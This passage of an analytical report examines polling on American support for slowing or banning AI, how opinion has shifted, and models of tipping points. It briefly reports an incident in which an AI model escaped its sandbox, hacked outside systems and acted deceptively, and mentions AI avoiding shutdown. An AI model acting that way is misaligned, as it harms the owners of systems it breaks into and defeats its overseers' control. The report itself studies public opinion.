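The pollsters with the best samples asked the least specific questions. AP-NORC and Pew recruit their panels at random, so their results should represent American adults fairly well, but they asked about the pace of AI development without proposing a policy. The AI Policy Institute asked about policies, but its respondents had volunteered for online panels. It adjusted the results for sex, race, education, age and 2024 vote, which cannot correct for every difference between volunteers and other people. Its stated margin of error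 of 4.2 percentage points does not account for the remaining differences.

Several sponsors also had a stake in the answers. The Future of Life Institute wants to prohibit superintelligence, and its poll found that 64% would either never allow superhuman AI or wait until it is safe. The AI Policy Institute argues for binding standards in its report, and standards won every pairing. Sponsors can produce a majority without doing anything improper, just by choosing which options to offer and how to describe them.

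Some people agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, a tendency called agreement bias. It may have inflated the share who agreed that companies should wait until they can control smarter-than-human AI (82%) and the share who agreed in an Ipsos poll that development needs to slow down (66%). Questions that make people choose between two options avoid this problem because they don't ask whether people agree with a statement.

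Some respondents to a Bryson Gillette poll may have supported conflicting approaches to AI development, which they could rate separately. Among people working in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, but heavily regulated development was the most popular approach. If it also had at least 52% support, some of these workers must have supported both, even though they should understand the difference. The sample probably included few such workers. In the full sample, 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development and 64% supported an immediate pause until developers prove AI safe. Many people may have endorsed both without deciding which they preferred.

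Many people also had little chance to form an opinion before they were polled. Only about half of the adults in Bryson Gillette's survey had thought about AI's long-term effects with any frequency, so the firm's descriptions may have influenced their answers, especially about superhuman AI. The firm told respondents that many researchers expect the step from expert-level to superhuman AI to take perhaps months or even weeks, and that supporters expect enormous benefits while critics warn of extreme risks. In the September 2026 poll that Gold reported, AI ranked last among 13 issues that voters cared about.

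The weaknesses affect some findings more than others. At least six polls, including two based on random samples, found that half or more of Americans think AI is moving too fast. Two organisations that worded their questions differently both found a preference for regulation over a ban. The evidence that most Americans prefer a ban to no regulation is weaker, because the same two organisations got conflicting results.

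### Men, women and the two parties

Women are more wary of AI than men are. The AI Policy Institute found that 65% of women and 47% of men were more concerned about AI's risks than excited about its growth. In Bryson Gillette's survey, women made up 55% of those who would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is safe, but only about a third of those who would let development continue. If 51% of the adults surveyed were women, then about 69% of women and 59% of men were in the cautious group, while about 11% of women and 22% of men would let development continue.

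Men were about twice as likely as women to welcome superhuman AI, but most men were still cautious. Blue Rose Research found a similar but smaller difference in general outlook. Among men, 48% were optimistic about the future of AI and 39% were pessimistic, compared with 40% and 43% among women.

Democrats are more likely than Republicans to want AI slowed, but the gap depends on the question. In the AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. In the Data for Progress poll, 72% of Democrats supported the pause-and-ban bill, as did 63% of Republicans, even though a Democratic representative and a senator who sits with the Democrats proposed it.

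The AI Policy Institute's results also differ by party. When the choice was between a ban and no regulation, 73% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 56% of Republicans chose the ban. The institute calls partisan differences negligible and says the widest gap in the survey was 11 points, on export controls, but the gap between Democrats and Republicans on this question was 17 points. When the alternative to a ban was standards, the gap was 8 points, and only 26% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans chose the ban.

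One reason for the gap may be that Republicans adopt the views of a Republican president. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that Donald Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown, arguing that it would give China an advantage. If so, the gap could narrow or reverse under another president. But Republicans are also more likely to think that economic growth and competition with countries such as China should be important aims of AI policy, which would give them reason to resist a slowdown under any president.

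White Americans seem somewhat warier than other groups. In the Fox News poll, white voters were more likely than nonwhite voters to say AI was moving too fast. In Blue Rose Research's survey, more Black respondents were optimistic than pessimistic (47% to 33%), as were more Hispanic respondents (46% to 36%), while white respondents were almost evenly divided. Age might explain part of this, since white Americans are older on average and older people in that survey were less optimistic.

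### Education, knowledge and work

Education makes little difference to opposition. In Bryson Gillette's survey, people who would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is safe had about the same education as adults in general. Those who welcomed it were slightly more likely to have been to college. Among white respondents in Blue Rose Research's survey, 44% of those with a degree and 43% of those without one were pessimistic about AI.

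Knowledge of AI seems to matter more, but tested knowledge is linked to more caution and self-rated knowledge to less. Bryson Gillette tested people by asking which of 16 things AI could already do. Of those with high scores, 72% would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is safe, compared with 49% of those with low scores. People who described their own knowledge as advanced or expert were more common among those who welcomed superhuman AI.

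The test itself may partly explain this. It gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take steps to avoid being shut down. People who follow the dangers of AI would know this, and people who fear AI for other reasons might guess it, so the test measured worry as well as knowledge. High scorers were also older (47% were 55 or over), which makes it harder to tell whether knowledge itself leads to caution.

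Technology workers are the most favourable to fast development. Among them, 39% supported unrestricted development, and they made up 22% of those who welcomed superhuman AI. But about a third of the AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues were most optimistic about a slower pace.

Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* reports that 56% of people in households earning under $50,000 a year worried about losing jobs to AI, compared with 47% of those with higher incomes. This does not establish that poorer people are more likely to want AI development stopped, because people who worry about jobs might prefer retraining or unemployment pay to a ban.

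Many people use AI and also want to restrict its development, as Marta does, even if few use it every working day like her. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 64% of adults would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is safe. Of these, 27% had never used AI tools, so about 73% had used them at least once. That is about 47% of all adults (0.64 × 0.73).

### Why the polls disagree about age

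In several polls, opposition is highest among older people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41% of voters under 35 were more concerned than excited about AI, rising to 50% of those aged 35 to 49, 53% of those aged 50 to 64 and 73% of those 65 and older. Tech Newsday reports that 79% of people 65 and older thought AI was advancing too quickly, the highest share of any age group. In the Fox News poll, people 65 and older were also more likely than those under 30 to say AI was advancing too quickly.

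Other polls find the opposite. Pew found that adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society. In the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 expressed more concern than people 60 or older, according to Fortune. Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 70% of Americans expected AI to reduce job opportunities, and that Generation Z was the most pessimistic.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in the survey questions. Asking whether people are more concerned or excited is likely to make young people look relaxed because more of them are excited, even if many also expect harm. A student might enjoy using AI but expect it to damage society and fear that it will take the job she is training for. Asked whether she is more excited or concerned, she might call herself neutral. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, a third of voters under 35 were neutral or unsure, compared with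 15% of those 65 and older.

But neutral answers explain only part of the age gap. Among voters who leaned one way or the other, 61% of those under 35 and 86% of those 65 and older were concerned, a gap of 25 points, compared with 32 when neutral answers are included.

Sampling could matter too. The AI Policy Institute surveyed likely voters, while AP-NORC and Pew surveyed all adults, including young people who seldom vote and may have less faith in institutions. The AI Policy Institute also used online volunteers instead of people chosen at random. But older people who volunteer for online surveys are probably more comfortable with technology than others their age. If that makes them less worried about AI, correcting for it would widen the age gap in the institute's survey.

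Timing may explain some of the rest. Gallup (2026) found that trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell between 2025 and 2026, especially among adults under 30. AP-NORC ran its poll in late September 2026, after the AI Policy Institute and Pew surveys. Young people may have changed their views during the year, but Pew had already found them pessimistic in February, so a recent change can't be the full explanation.

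In a single survey from autumn 2025, people aged 55 and over made up 45% of those who would never develop superhuman AI or would wait until it is safe. Adults under 35 made up 39% of those who would let development continue. Young Americans may be at least as likely as older Americans to expect harm from AI, but less likely to want it stopped. Young people may have become more opposed to AI since then.

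### Types of attitude

The Institute for Family Studies (2026) asked US registered voters which of four descriptions came closest to how they saw AI. 36% chose "a big threat", 35% "concerning", 21% "intriguing" and 8% "exciting". The AI Policy Institute offered six answers and found similar results, with 34% mostly concerned about AI and 5% mostly excited.

About a third of Americans therefore take a strongly negative view of AI, and between one in twenty and one in twelve are strongly enthusiastic. The negative group is about as large as the 30% who would never allow superhuman AI, but the figures come from different surveys, so the two groups may not be the same people. Someone may see AI as a big threat because of deepfakes and want better policing rather than a ban, or oppose superhuman AI on religious grounds while finding today's chatbots merely concerning. Asking one sample both questions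 would show how far the groups overlap.

Only about a third of voters see AI as a big threat, so a majority for a ban would also need people in the middle, who find AI merely concerning, or even intriguing. Forced-choice questions suggest that many of them will accept a ban if they see no other protection, but prefer standards when those are an option.

### Other countries

Attitudes to AI differ between countries, and Americans are among the more worried. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries, found people in Asia and Latin America more excited about AI and people in Europe and North America more nervous. This difference does not show how many people in any country want AI stopped, because people can be nervous without wanting a ban, and excited people may still favour strict rules. But more than half of the world's population lives in Asia. If people there are as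 reluctant to stop AI as their excitement suggests, a majority of Americans could favour a ban that most of humanity would reject.

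## Is opposition growing, and what would make it grow further?

Americans are more worried about AI than they were in 2021, but most of the increase came between 2022 and 2023. Several surveys found a further rise in 2026, especially among young people. It is less clear whether more people want AI banned, because pollsters have rarely repeated a question about a ban. Fear for jobs has also grown, and wider use of AI has not made Americans as a whole like it more.

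### Worry since 2021

A difference between two polls is good evidence of a trend only if the pollsters put the same question to similar people. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) compares six years of answers on how the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel:

| Year | More concerned than excited | Equally concerned and excited | More excited than concerned |
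|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 (June) | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 percentage points between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, when ChatGPT was becoming widely known after its launch in November 2022. Concern has barely changed since.

Other repeated questions do show a rise after 2025. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 55% of US adults expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up from 44% eleven months earlier. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share who expected more good than harm fell by 4. Much of the rise may therefore have come from people who were previously undecided. Only Quinnipiac found a large increase, perhaps because Pew offered a middle answer and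 Quinnipiac did not.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) has a longer series on a similar question. The share of adults who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Opponents of AI could show a surge by starting in 2025, even though the share has barely changed since 2023, the year an AI company might prefer to start from.

Among adults under 30, however, the figure rose from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026. They make up about a fifth of US adults, so the overall figure could stay level only if older adults became less negative by roughly five points. This change may partly explain why polls disagree about age.

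Teenagers and young adults have also become angrier about AI. Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026) reports that 31% of Americans aged 14 to 29 said AI made them angry, up from 22% in 2025. The share who felt excited fell from 36% to 22%, and the share who felt hopeful fell from 27% to 18%. About 42% felt anxious in both years.

The change in Britain is smaller. King's College London found that 52% of UK adults thought AI had more risks than benefits in June 2026, up from 48% in October 2023. If the earlier survey was about as large as the later one, chance alone could produce a difference of about three points. The four-point rise is probably real, but only just large enough to detect.

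Overall US opinion on AI can stay stable while groups within the country shift sharply in opposite directions. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* reports that 46% of adults had confidence in AI to act in the public interest in summer 2026, almost the same share as in late 2024. But confidence fell from 56% to 44% among Democrats and rose from 45% to 56% among Republicans. Donald Trump replaced a Democratic president between the two surveys, so the reversal supports the idea that views of AI partly depend on who is in office.

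### Support for a ban

People can become more worried about AI without becoming more likely to support a ban. One measure of that support is the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which the Sentience Institute, a research group, has run since 2021. In 2023, 63% of Americans supported banning the development of AI smarter than humans, according to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*.

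Several later results could be compared with the 63% from 2023, and the apparent trend depends on which one is used. Support has stayed level if the comparison is with the Future of Life Institute's 64% for "never" or "not until safe", halved if it is with the institute's 30% for "never" alone, and fallen by two thirds if it is with the 21% who preferred a ban to safety standards in the AI Policy Institute's survey.

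None of these comparisons is sound. AIMS asked people about one proposal, while the later polls offered several. AIMS also excludes people with no opinion from its percentages. The Future of Life Institute's 64% would have been 76% if it had excluded the 16% whose answers its pollster classed as ambiguous.

Wording affects the results even within AIMS. When asked about support for government regulation that slows AI development, 71% of respondents were in favour, but when asked about opposition to it, 37% were opposed, which leaves at most 63% in favour.

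AIMS has repeated one question about a ban on developing sentient AI, meaning AI with experiences of its own. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports that support for the ban was 58% in 2021, 62% in 2023 and 66% in late 2024. The 2024 sample had 1,099 people. If the 2021 sample was of similar size, the eight-point rise is probably too large to be chance.

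The same researchers put the question to 1,510 people on Prolific, a website that recruits participants for studies, and only 57% supported the ban. If they had switched to Prolific after 2023, they would have reported a fall from 62% to 57% even though support was rising.

Support for a ban on sentient AI therefore seems to have grown, at least until the end of 2024. But it may not be a good guide to support for a ban on superintelligence, because some people would ban sentient AI to spare machines from suffering and might accept a very capable system that felt nothing. In more recent Quinnipiac polls, the share of adults who thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026, but many of them may want nothing stronger than safety standards.

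### Fear for jobs

Expectations about work have worsened faster than most other attitudes. Quinnipiac found that the share of adults who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% to 70% in eleven months. Gallup found a smaller rise, from 73% in 2025 to 79% in 2026, in the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Employed people are less worried about their own jobs. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30% were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, up from 21%.

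Zach Hrynowski, an education researcher at Gallup, suggested in Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) that poorer prospects for entry-level workers may explain young people's anger. Gallup's figures fit that explanation. 48% of employed members of Generation Z thought the risks of AI in the workforce outweighed its benefits, up from 37% a year earlier.

But people who expect AI to destroy jobs don't always dislike it. In Quinnipiac's 2026 survey, 81% of Generation Z expected fewer job opportunities, versus 57% of people born between 1928 and 1945. Yet half of the older group were not excited about AI at all, compared with 26% of Generation Z.

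King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) found that 34% of British university students expected AI to eliminate jobs so fast that it would cause civil unrest, compared with 22% of the public. Yet students were also much more likely to think AI was positive for humanity (43% to 24%). Perhaps they expect to benefit personally, or think AI's benefits would outweigh the harm from unrest.

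In the UK, 57% of the public expected AI to eliminate far more jobs than it creates. This is better evidence of why people worry about AI than of what they want done about it.

### Incidents and data centres

In the summer of 2026, the public learned that an OpenAI model had escaped its sandbox (a closed testing environment), hacked outside systems and acted deceptively. This is known as the Hugging Face incident, after a company that hosts AI models. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes how the incident affected focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who turned dials to show their reactions as they listened to a script.

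The first script, in late July, cited warnings about catastrophe from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. Liberals found them fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round in August, Engagious replaced the warnings with the story of the incident. Catastrophic risks that had seemed like conjecture now seemed plausible, and many participants were horrified.

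This was not a controlled experiment, because Engagious also changed other parts of the script. It replaced a claim that AI makes people dumber with one that it is dehumanising, and added an admission that the risks sounded like science fiction. Different people may also have attended the two rounds. The result is still plausible, because listeners can question the motives of an executive who warns about his own product, whereas an incident has already happened.

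Most participants had not heard of the incident before their session, so it can't yet have changed many minds on its own. It also couldn't have caused the trends described above, because Pew and Quinnipiac had finished their 2026 surveys by the end of June, and Rutgers by 1 August. The next surveys that repeat these questions will give a better idea of its effect.

Data centres affect people more directly. Quinnipiac found that 65% of adults opposed an AI data centre in their community. When it offered these opponents three reasons, 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. None of these reasons concerns AI itself, but a campaign against a data centre might introduce people worried about their bills to people worried about superintelligence. It is not known whether the first group would then adopt the second group's views.

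### Does using AI make people like it?

Frequent users of AI are usually more positive about it. Gallup found that 18% of daily users aged 14 to 29 were angry about AI, compared with 59% of those who never used it. This difference doesn't prove that non-users would become less angry if they tried a chatbot.

The difference could instead arise because people who are angry about AI avoid using it. Daniel, for example, would still object to image generators if he had a free subscription. Pauketat and colleagues also found that their Prolific participants had used AI more than their nationally representative sample and saw less risk in it. But experience did not reliably explain the difference between the samples. On one measure, more exposure to AI went with seeing less of a threat, and on another it went with seeing more.

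Anger about AI has risen along with its use, which is some evidence against the belief that familiarity brings acceptance. Rutgers found that the share of US adults who had used at least one major AI tool rose from 50% in late 2024 to 72% in summer 2026, while the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% to 30%. If starting to use AI reduced a person's chance of being angry by 41 percentage points, the gap between Gallup's non-users and daily users, the 22-point increase in use should have reduced anger by about 9 points (0.22 × 41). Anger instead rose by 11 points, so other factors would have had to add about 20.

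That calculation is crude, because Gallup's figures cover only young people and many of the new users surely don't use AI every day. Familiarity with AI could also have reduced opposition, but by less than bad news increased it. If reluctant people start using AI at work (31% of employed adults told Rutgers that their job requires it), users as a group will become less enthusiastic even if nobody changes their mind.

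This last explanation does not fit Generation Z well. Gallup found that the share who use AI daily had hardly changed in a year, so there was no large influx of reluctant users. Yet daily users' excitement fell by 18 points and their hopefulness by 11. Their anger and anxiety stayed about the same, which suggests that frequent users became disappointed and that the growth in anger came from people who use AI less.

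To learn whether using AI improves people's attitudes toward it, or whether people who already like it are more likely to use it, researchers would have to give AI tools to randomly chosen non-users and later compare them with non-users who got nothing. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, would provide weaker evidence but could show whether attitudes improved before or after people started using AI. Repeated surveys of the whole population can't settle either question, but they suggest that wider use is unlikely to end opposition by itself.

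Using AI could also weaken opposition by making people dependent on it. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that people will see more to lose from restraint as AI becomes part of the economy, the armed forces and daily life, although job losses and misuse could push opinion the other way. Even people who dislike AI could fear losing it. The paper therefore recommends that any restraint should ideally leave existing systems running, which would let voters support a ban on superintelligence without giving up their chatbots.

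### Which arguments move people

Campaigners disagree on whether to talk about extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and found that risks to jobs and to children had the most potential to mobilise them. Existential risk, the danger that AI could destroy humanity, came last in every demographic group.

People may worry less about an AI takeover than about more familiar harms for three reasons: they avoid thinking about death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth proceeds, and they respond most to dangers they can connect with their own lives. Any parent can imagine a chatbot harming a child, but no one has experienced anything like an AI takeover. Online searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until August 2025, when newspapers reported suicides involving AI.

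The researchers work for organisations that want to mobilise the public, so they had reason to look for whatever message works, but no obvious reason to favour messages about jobs over messages about extinction. The more serious limitation is that they ran their test before the incidents of 2026. If the extinction message failed to move people because it seemed abstract, a real escape by an AI system might make it somewhat more persuasive, as the focus groups suggest.

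Arguments about extinction can also shift views in a small, interested audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed 89 people at Harvard in March 2026, before and after a discussion of a book that argues superintelligence would kill everyone. Afterwards, their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment was 70%. People who choose to attend such an event are not typical of the public.

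An argument that persuades people on its own may fail when somebody answers it. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes four versions of an informal poll on arguments that AI is risky. The author found the results very confusing, and one reader commented that adding counterarguments had dramatically reversed the effect. In a real campaign over a ban, AI companies would supply the counterarguments. Engagious tested an optimistic script, and participants disbelieved many of its claims about health, food and the economy. But a company spending its own money might write a better one.

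These tests measured concern, willingness to act or reactions to arguments, so none of them shows which message would win the most votes for a ban. In the focus groups, participants who feared catastrophe and those who didn't both supported six policies, including a "kill switch" and mandatory incident reports, but none of the six was a ban. Fear of catastrophe may matter more for a ban, because weaker rules can satisfy people who worry about lesser harms.

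### Accidents as warning shots

Some philosophers doubt that argument alone will ever produce a ban. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, consider how humanity might survive the development of AI, and one of their possibilities is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more powerful. They suggest that accidents could bring it about. Their case has four steps:

1. Humanity's survival may depend on such a ban.
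2. Governments will not agree to one unless they believe that AI is extremely dangerous, and accidents could convince them.
3. Safety work prevents accidents, but companies go on to build more powerful systems that the same safety work may not control.
4. Preventing an accident can therefore have a hidden cost, because it makes a ban less likely.

They illustrate this with an imaginary case in which safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is alarmed enough to halt development, and in 2040 a stronger system gets past the technology and destroys humanity. If the city had been destroyed, the survivors might have banned AI in time.

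A large accident would probably lead to a ban but is unlikely to happen. Smaller accidents are likely, but they probably wouldn't be enough. An AI system would also have to be the obvious cause, and the fault would have to be hard to fix, or else companies could correct it and carry on. Near-accidents might be enough. The Hugging Face incident meets some of these conditions, since an AI system plainly did the hacking, but a company could still blame it on a faulty test environment that engineers can repair.

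Cappelen and colleagues recommend "accident leveraging", which means working to ensure that an accident, if it happens, leads to a ban. Supporters would blame an accident on the whole industry rather than on a few bad actors. They might also prefer laws that make companies liable for damage over laws that require a licence, because licensing prevents more accidents.

The obvious objection is that it is wrong to let people come to harm to win support. Cappelen and colleagues reply that their argument does not imply that anyone should let a given accident happen, because preventing it might hardly change the chance of a ban and would certainly spare its victims.

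This reply depends on the numbers. Suppose an accident would kill 1,000 people and raise the chance of a ban by a tenth of a percentage point, and that a ban would reduce the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point. With eight billion people alive, letting the accident happen would save 80,000 lives on average (0.001 × 0.01 × 8 billion). If the accident raised the chance of a ban by only a thousandth of a percentage point, it would save 800 lives on average, fewer than the 1,000 it killed, so preventing it would be better. Nobody knows these probabilities well enough to choose between the two answers. Someone who thinks it wrong to sacrifice 1,000 people for a speculative benefit would reject the calculation in both cases.

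The objection is much weaker against using accidents that have already happened. Engagious harmed nobody by telling focus groups about the Hugging Face incident. Preferring laws that allow more accidents is what needs a moral defence.

### Mass job loss

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred argue that Cappelen and colleagues never provide this defence. They doubt that it is permissible to make serious harm much more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They also think the plan may fail because a dangerous AI system might behave well until it is too powerful to stop, without causing the accidents the plan depends on.

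They propose to rely on unemployment instead. They expect widespread anger if AI replaces workers quickly, as when the Luddites rebelled against machinery. Trade unions could turn this anger into a demand for a ban, with help from small businesses that also stand to lose. Unions already have members in many countries, so they could press several governments at once, which a small group of AI safety experts could not. Companies also can't dismiss mass unemployment as a technical fault.

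The argument requires job losses to be sudden. If they come slowly, some workers will find new jobs, others will blame themselves for failing to learn new skills, and governments will placate the rest with small concessions. Sterri and Skjelbred accept that opponents of AI might therefore have to support faster automation for a time and oppose measures that soften its effects, such as a basic income.

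They admit that this too means allowing harm in order to win support, and call it "ethically dubious". But they argue that automation is normally a permissible way to harm people. In their view, firms may replace workers with machines if they give proper notice, largely because automation benefits almost everyone in the long run. They say that deliberately allowing accidents is closer to terrorism.

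The reply has two weaknesses. First, automation's harm to workers is acceptable partly because of its long-term benefits, but this strategy would use that harm to win a ban that stops the technology before it delivers many of those benefits. Second, even if a firm may replace a translator with a cheaper machine, it doesn't follow that campaigners may oppose the income support that would help her pay the rent.

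Sterri and Skjelbred also acknowledge that mass unemployment could make catastrophe more likely by leaving more skilled people willing to misuse AI, bringing authoritarian governments to power or increasing the risk of war. They answer that slowing automation would be hard and would not stop research, so companies might later release much stronger systems all at once. This is a reason to doubt slowing automation as an alternative, but it does not show that workers in a crisis would demand a ban on research instead of compensation or protection for their own jobs.

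Workers would also have little reason to follow people who had helped to put them out of work. Sterri and Skjelbred suggest that some members of the AI safety community speed up automation while others organise the workers it displaces. They leave open whether the two groups could coordinate without the public finding out, which is harder now that the plan has been published in a journal.

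## How does a committed minority become a majority?

A minority can grow when others follow its example, when its members argue more stubbornly than everyone else, or when people discover that many others secretly agreed with them. Researchers have modeled all these processes. Much of their work concerns the **committed minority**, a group that holds its position whatever others do, and the **tipping point**, the size at which a minority's position begins to spread to most of the population. Most estimates of the tipping point fall between 10% and 40%, but they come from simulated conversations and a game about naming faces, so they may not apply to opposition to AI.

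### Waiting for others to go first

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them, such as joining a riot or a strike. A person's threshold is the share of the group that must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will act even if nobody else does, and someone who would never join has a threshold of 100%.

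Granovetter imagined 100 people in a square. One has a threshold of 0, another a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting.

If someone with a threshold of 2 replaces the person with a threshold of 1, the person with a threshold of 0 still breaks a window, but everyone else is waiting to see at least two rioters. The riot ends with one participant, although the two crowds are almost identical.

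Granovetter concluded that it is risky to infer what people want from what a group does. In his example, two crowds have almost identical preferences, but everyone riots in one and only one person riots in the other. Newspapers would describe the first as a crowd of radicals and the second as a lone troublemaker among solid citizens. By the same reasoning, the absence of mass protests against AI does not show that few people would join one.

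In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and *r*(*t*) the share who have joined by time *t*. Then *r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*)), and the process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. The spread of thresholds can matter as much as their average. Suppose the thresholds of 100 people follow a bell curve with an average of 25. If the standard deviation is 10, about one person riots. If it is 15, nearly everyone does, because the wider spread includes enough people with low thresholds to set off the rest.

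A refusal to build superintelligence could spread this way inside an AI company. One engineer who refuses may lose her job, but the company can hardly dismiss half its staff. Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher strike thresholds than teachers with it. Similarly, an engineer whose visa depends on her job probably has a higher threshold than a colleague who is rich from company shares.

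The model takes people's preferences as given, so it is better suited to protests and strikes than to changes of opinion. Macy and Evtushenko's *Threshold Models Revised* lists several obstacles to collective action, including fear of disapproval and the temptation to free ride, which means benefiting from other people's efforts without contributing. Free riding is a serious problem for opponents of AI because a ban that prevented a catastrophe would protect people who stayed at home as well as those who marched for it.

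### Persuasion by people who never change their minds

Opinions can also spread through conversation. Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2011), in *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities*, simulated a population in which everyone holds opinion A, opinion B or both. At each step, the computer picks a speaker and a listener at random. The speaker voices an opinion, choosing at random if they hold both, and one of two things follows:

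- If the listener already holds that opinion, both people drop any other opinion.
- If the listener does not hold it, they add it and now hold both.

A person who holds B must therefore hear A twice in a row to change sides. After the first time, they hold both opinions. If they next hear A, they keep only A, but if they next hear B, they go back to B.

Xie and colleagues gave a few people a permanent commitment to A and started everyone else with B. Committed people can convert others but never change their own minds, so the only outcome that can last forever is unanimous support for A, however long it takes to reach.

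In a very large population where anyone can talk to anyone, the time needed to reach unanimity changes abruptly when the committed group reaches 9.79% of the population. Below that size, the time grows exponentially with the population, so a whole country would in practice never become unanimous. Above it, the time grows only with the logarithm of the population, so a million people need about twice as long as a thousand. Just below the tipping point, about 65% of people still hold only B, so pollsters might see a comfortable majority for B shortly before it disappears.

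The 10% figure depends on how easily people in the model change their minds. Xie and colleagues thought the model suited situations where people have little to lose by changing their opinion, or do so without deliberating. Real people also differ in how firmly they hold their views, and *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017), a review of such models, reports tipping points between 10% and 40% when commitment varies in this way.

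Their historical illustration does little to support the 10% figure. They note that the American civil-rights movement took off shortly after Black Americans passed 10% of the population, but that percentage counts all Black Americans, not only committed campaigners.

### An experiment with names

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) looked for a tipping point among real people. They put 194 internet users into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed both partners the same face, and each typed a name for it. Both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they did not. People saw only their own answers and their partners', and did not know how large the group was.

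Every group soon settled on a single name. The researchers then added confederates who always used a different one. They ran five trials, each with two groups. Confederates made up less than 25% of one group and at least 25% of the other.

| Confederates' share of the group | Other members who used the new name by the end |
|---|---|
| Below 25% (largest: 21%) | 6% on average |
| 25% to 27% | 72% to 100% |
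| 31% | 100% |

In one trial, a single extra confederate was enough to turn failure into success. In groups where the new name failed, the few converts eventually went back to the old one.

Participants behaved roughly as if they remembered their last dozen rounds and picked the name that would have earned them the most in those rounds. This rule correctly predicted 80% of their choices, and in simulations of large populations it gave a tipping point of 24.3%. A smaller minority would be enough to tip people with shorter memories. This may help explain why the experiment's figure is higher than the 10% in the conversation model, where people can adopt an opinion after hearing it twice.

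The experiment had only ten groups, and none had a committed share between 21% and 25%, so it cannot locate the tipping point exactly. Centola and colleagues did not expect 25% to be universal, because emotional attachment to an old habit could make people harder to win over. In their model, though, the committed group would need to be only slightly larger to overcome this. Nobody in the experiment had a reason to care which name won, unlike a programmer who likes her coding assistant and whose colleagues may turn against AI.

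### When the other side is committed too

AI also has committed supporters, including people whose careers and savings depend on it. *Evolution of opinions on social networks in the presence of competing committed groups* (Xie, Emenheiser and colleagues, 2011) added a committed group for opinion B to the conversation model.

In one simulation of 200 people, 10% were committed to side A, 10% were committed to side B, and everyone else started on side B. After 2,500 steps, B still had a large majority. When 12.5% were committed to A instead of 10%, A took over within 250 steps. A needs a smaller advantage as the group committed to B grows, and needs none once that group reaches about 16.2% of the population.

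Above that size there is no tipping point, and each addition to one side's committed group wins it only a little more support. If 20% of people are committed to each side, the two opinions end up with equal support. A large group committed to supporting AI could therefore prevent a landslide against it, leaving both sides to win over the undecided gradually.

The model leaves out newspapers, advertising and demonstrations, so money makes no difference in it. In practice, a group can pay people to act as if they were committed. Centola and colleagues cite research on the Chinese government's use of paid commenters to steer discussion on social media. An AI company or a campaign against AI could do the same, making its supporters seem more numerous than they are.

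### Hidden agreement

A minority may also be larger than it looks. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran distinguished a person's private preference, which they would express in a secret ballot, from the public preference they show to others. He called the gap "preference falsification" and used it to explain why revolutions surprise almost everyone.

In Kuran's model, people weigh two things when they decide which side to support in public. One is how others will treat them, which improves as their chosen side gains supporters. The other is the discomfort of hiding what they think, which is worst for people whose private views are furthest from their public ones. Nobody expects to change the outcome alone, so the outcome itself does not enter into the decision. Opposition can then grow as follows:

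1. People form an expectation of how many others will oppose the government openly.
2. Those who dislike the government enough to speak out at that level of support do so.
3. If more people speak out than expected, everyone raises their estimate.
4. The higher estimate makes it safer to speak, so people with milder objections join in.

The process stops when the number who speak out matches what people expect. In one of Kuran's examples, no one opposes the government openly, and this is stable because no one expects others to. But if people came to believe that more than 20% were opposed, open opposition would grow until it was unanimous. In another example, people would have to believe that more than 50% were opposed, and open opposition would stop growing at 80%. In a third, 20% of people privately side with the opposition completely, yet nobody speaks out. Growing discontent can therefore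 make a revolution possible without setting it off.

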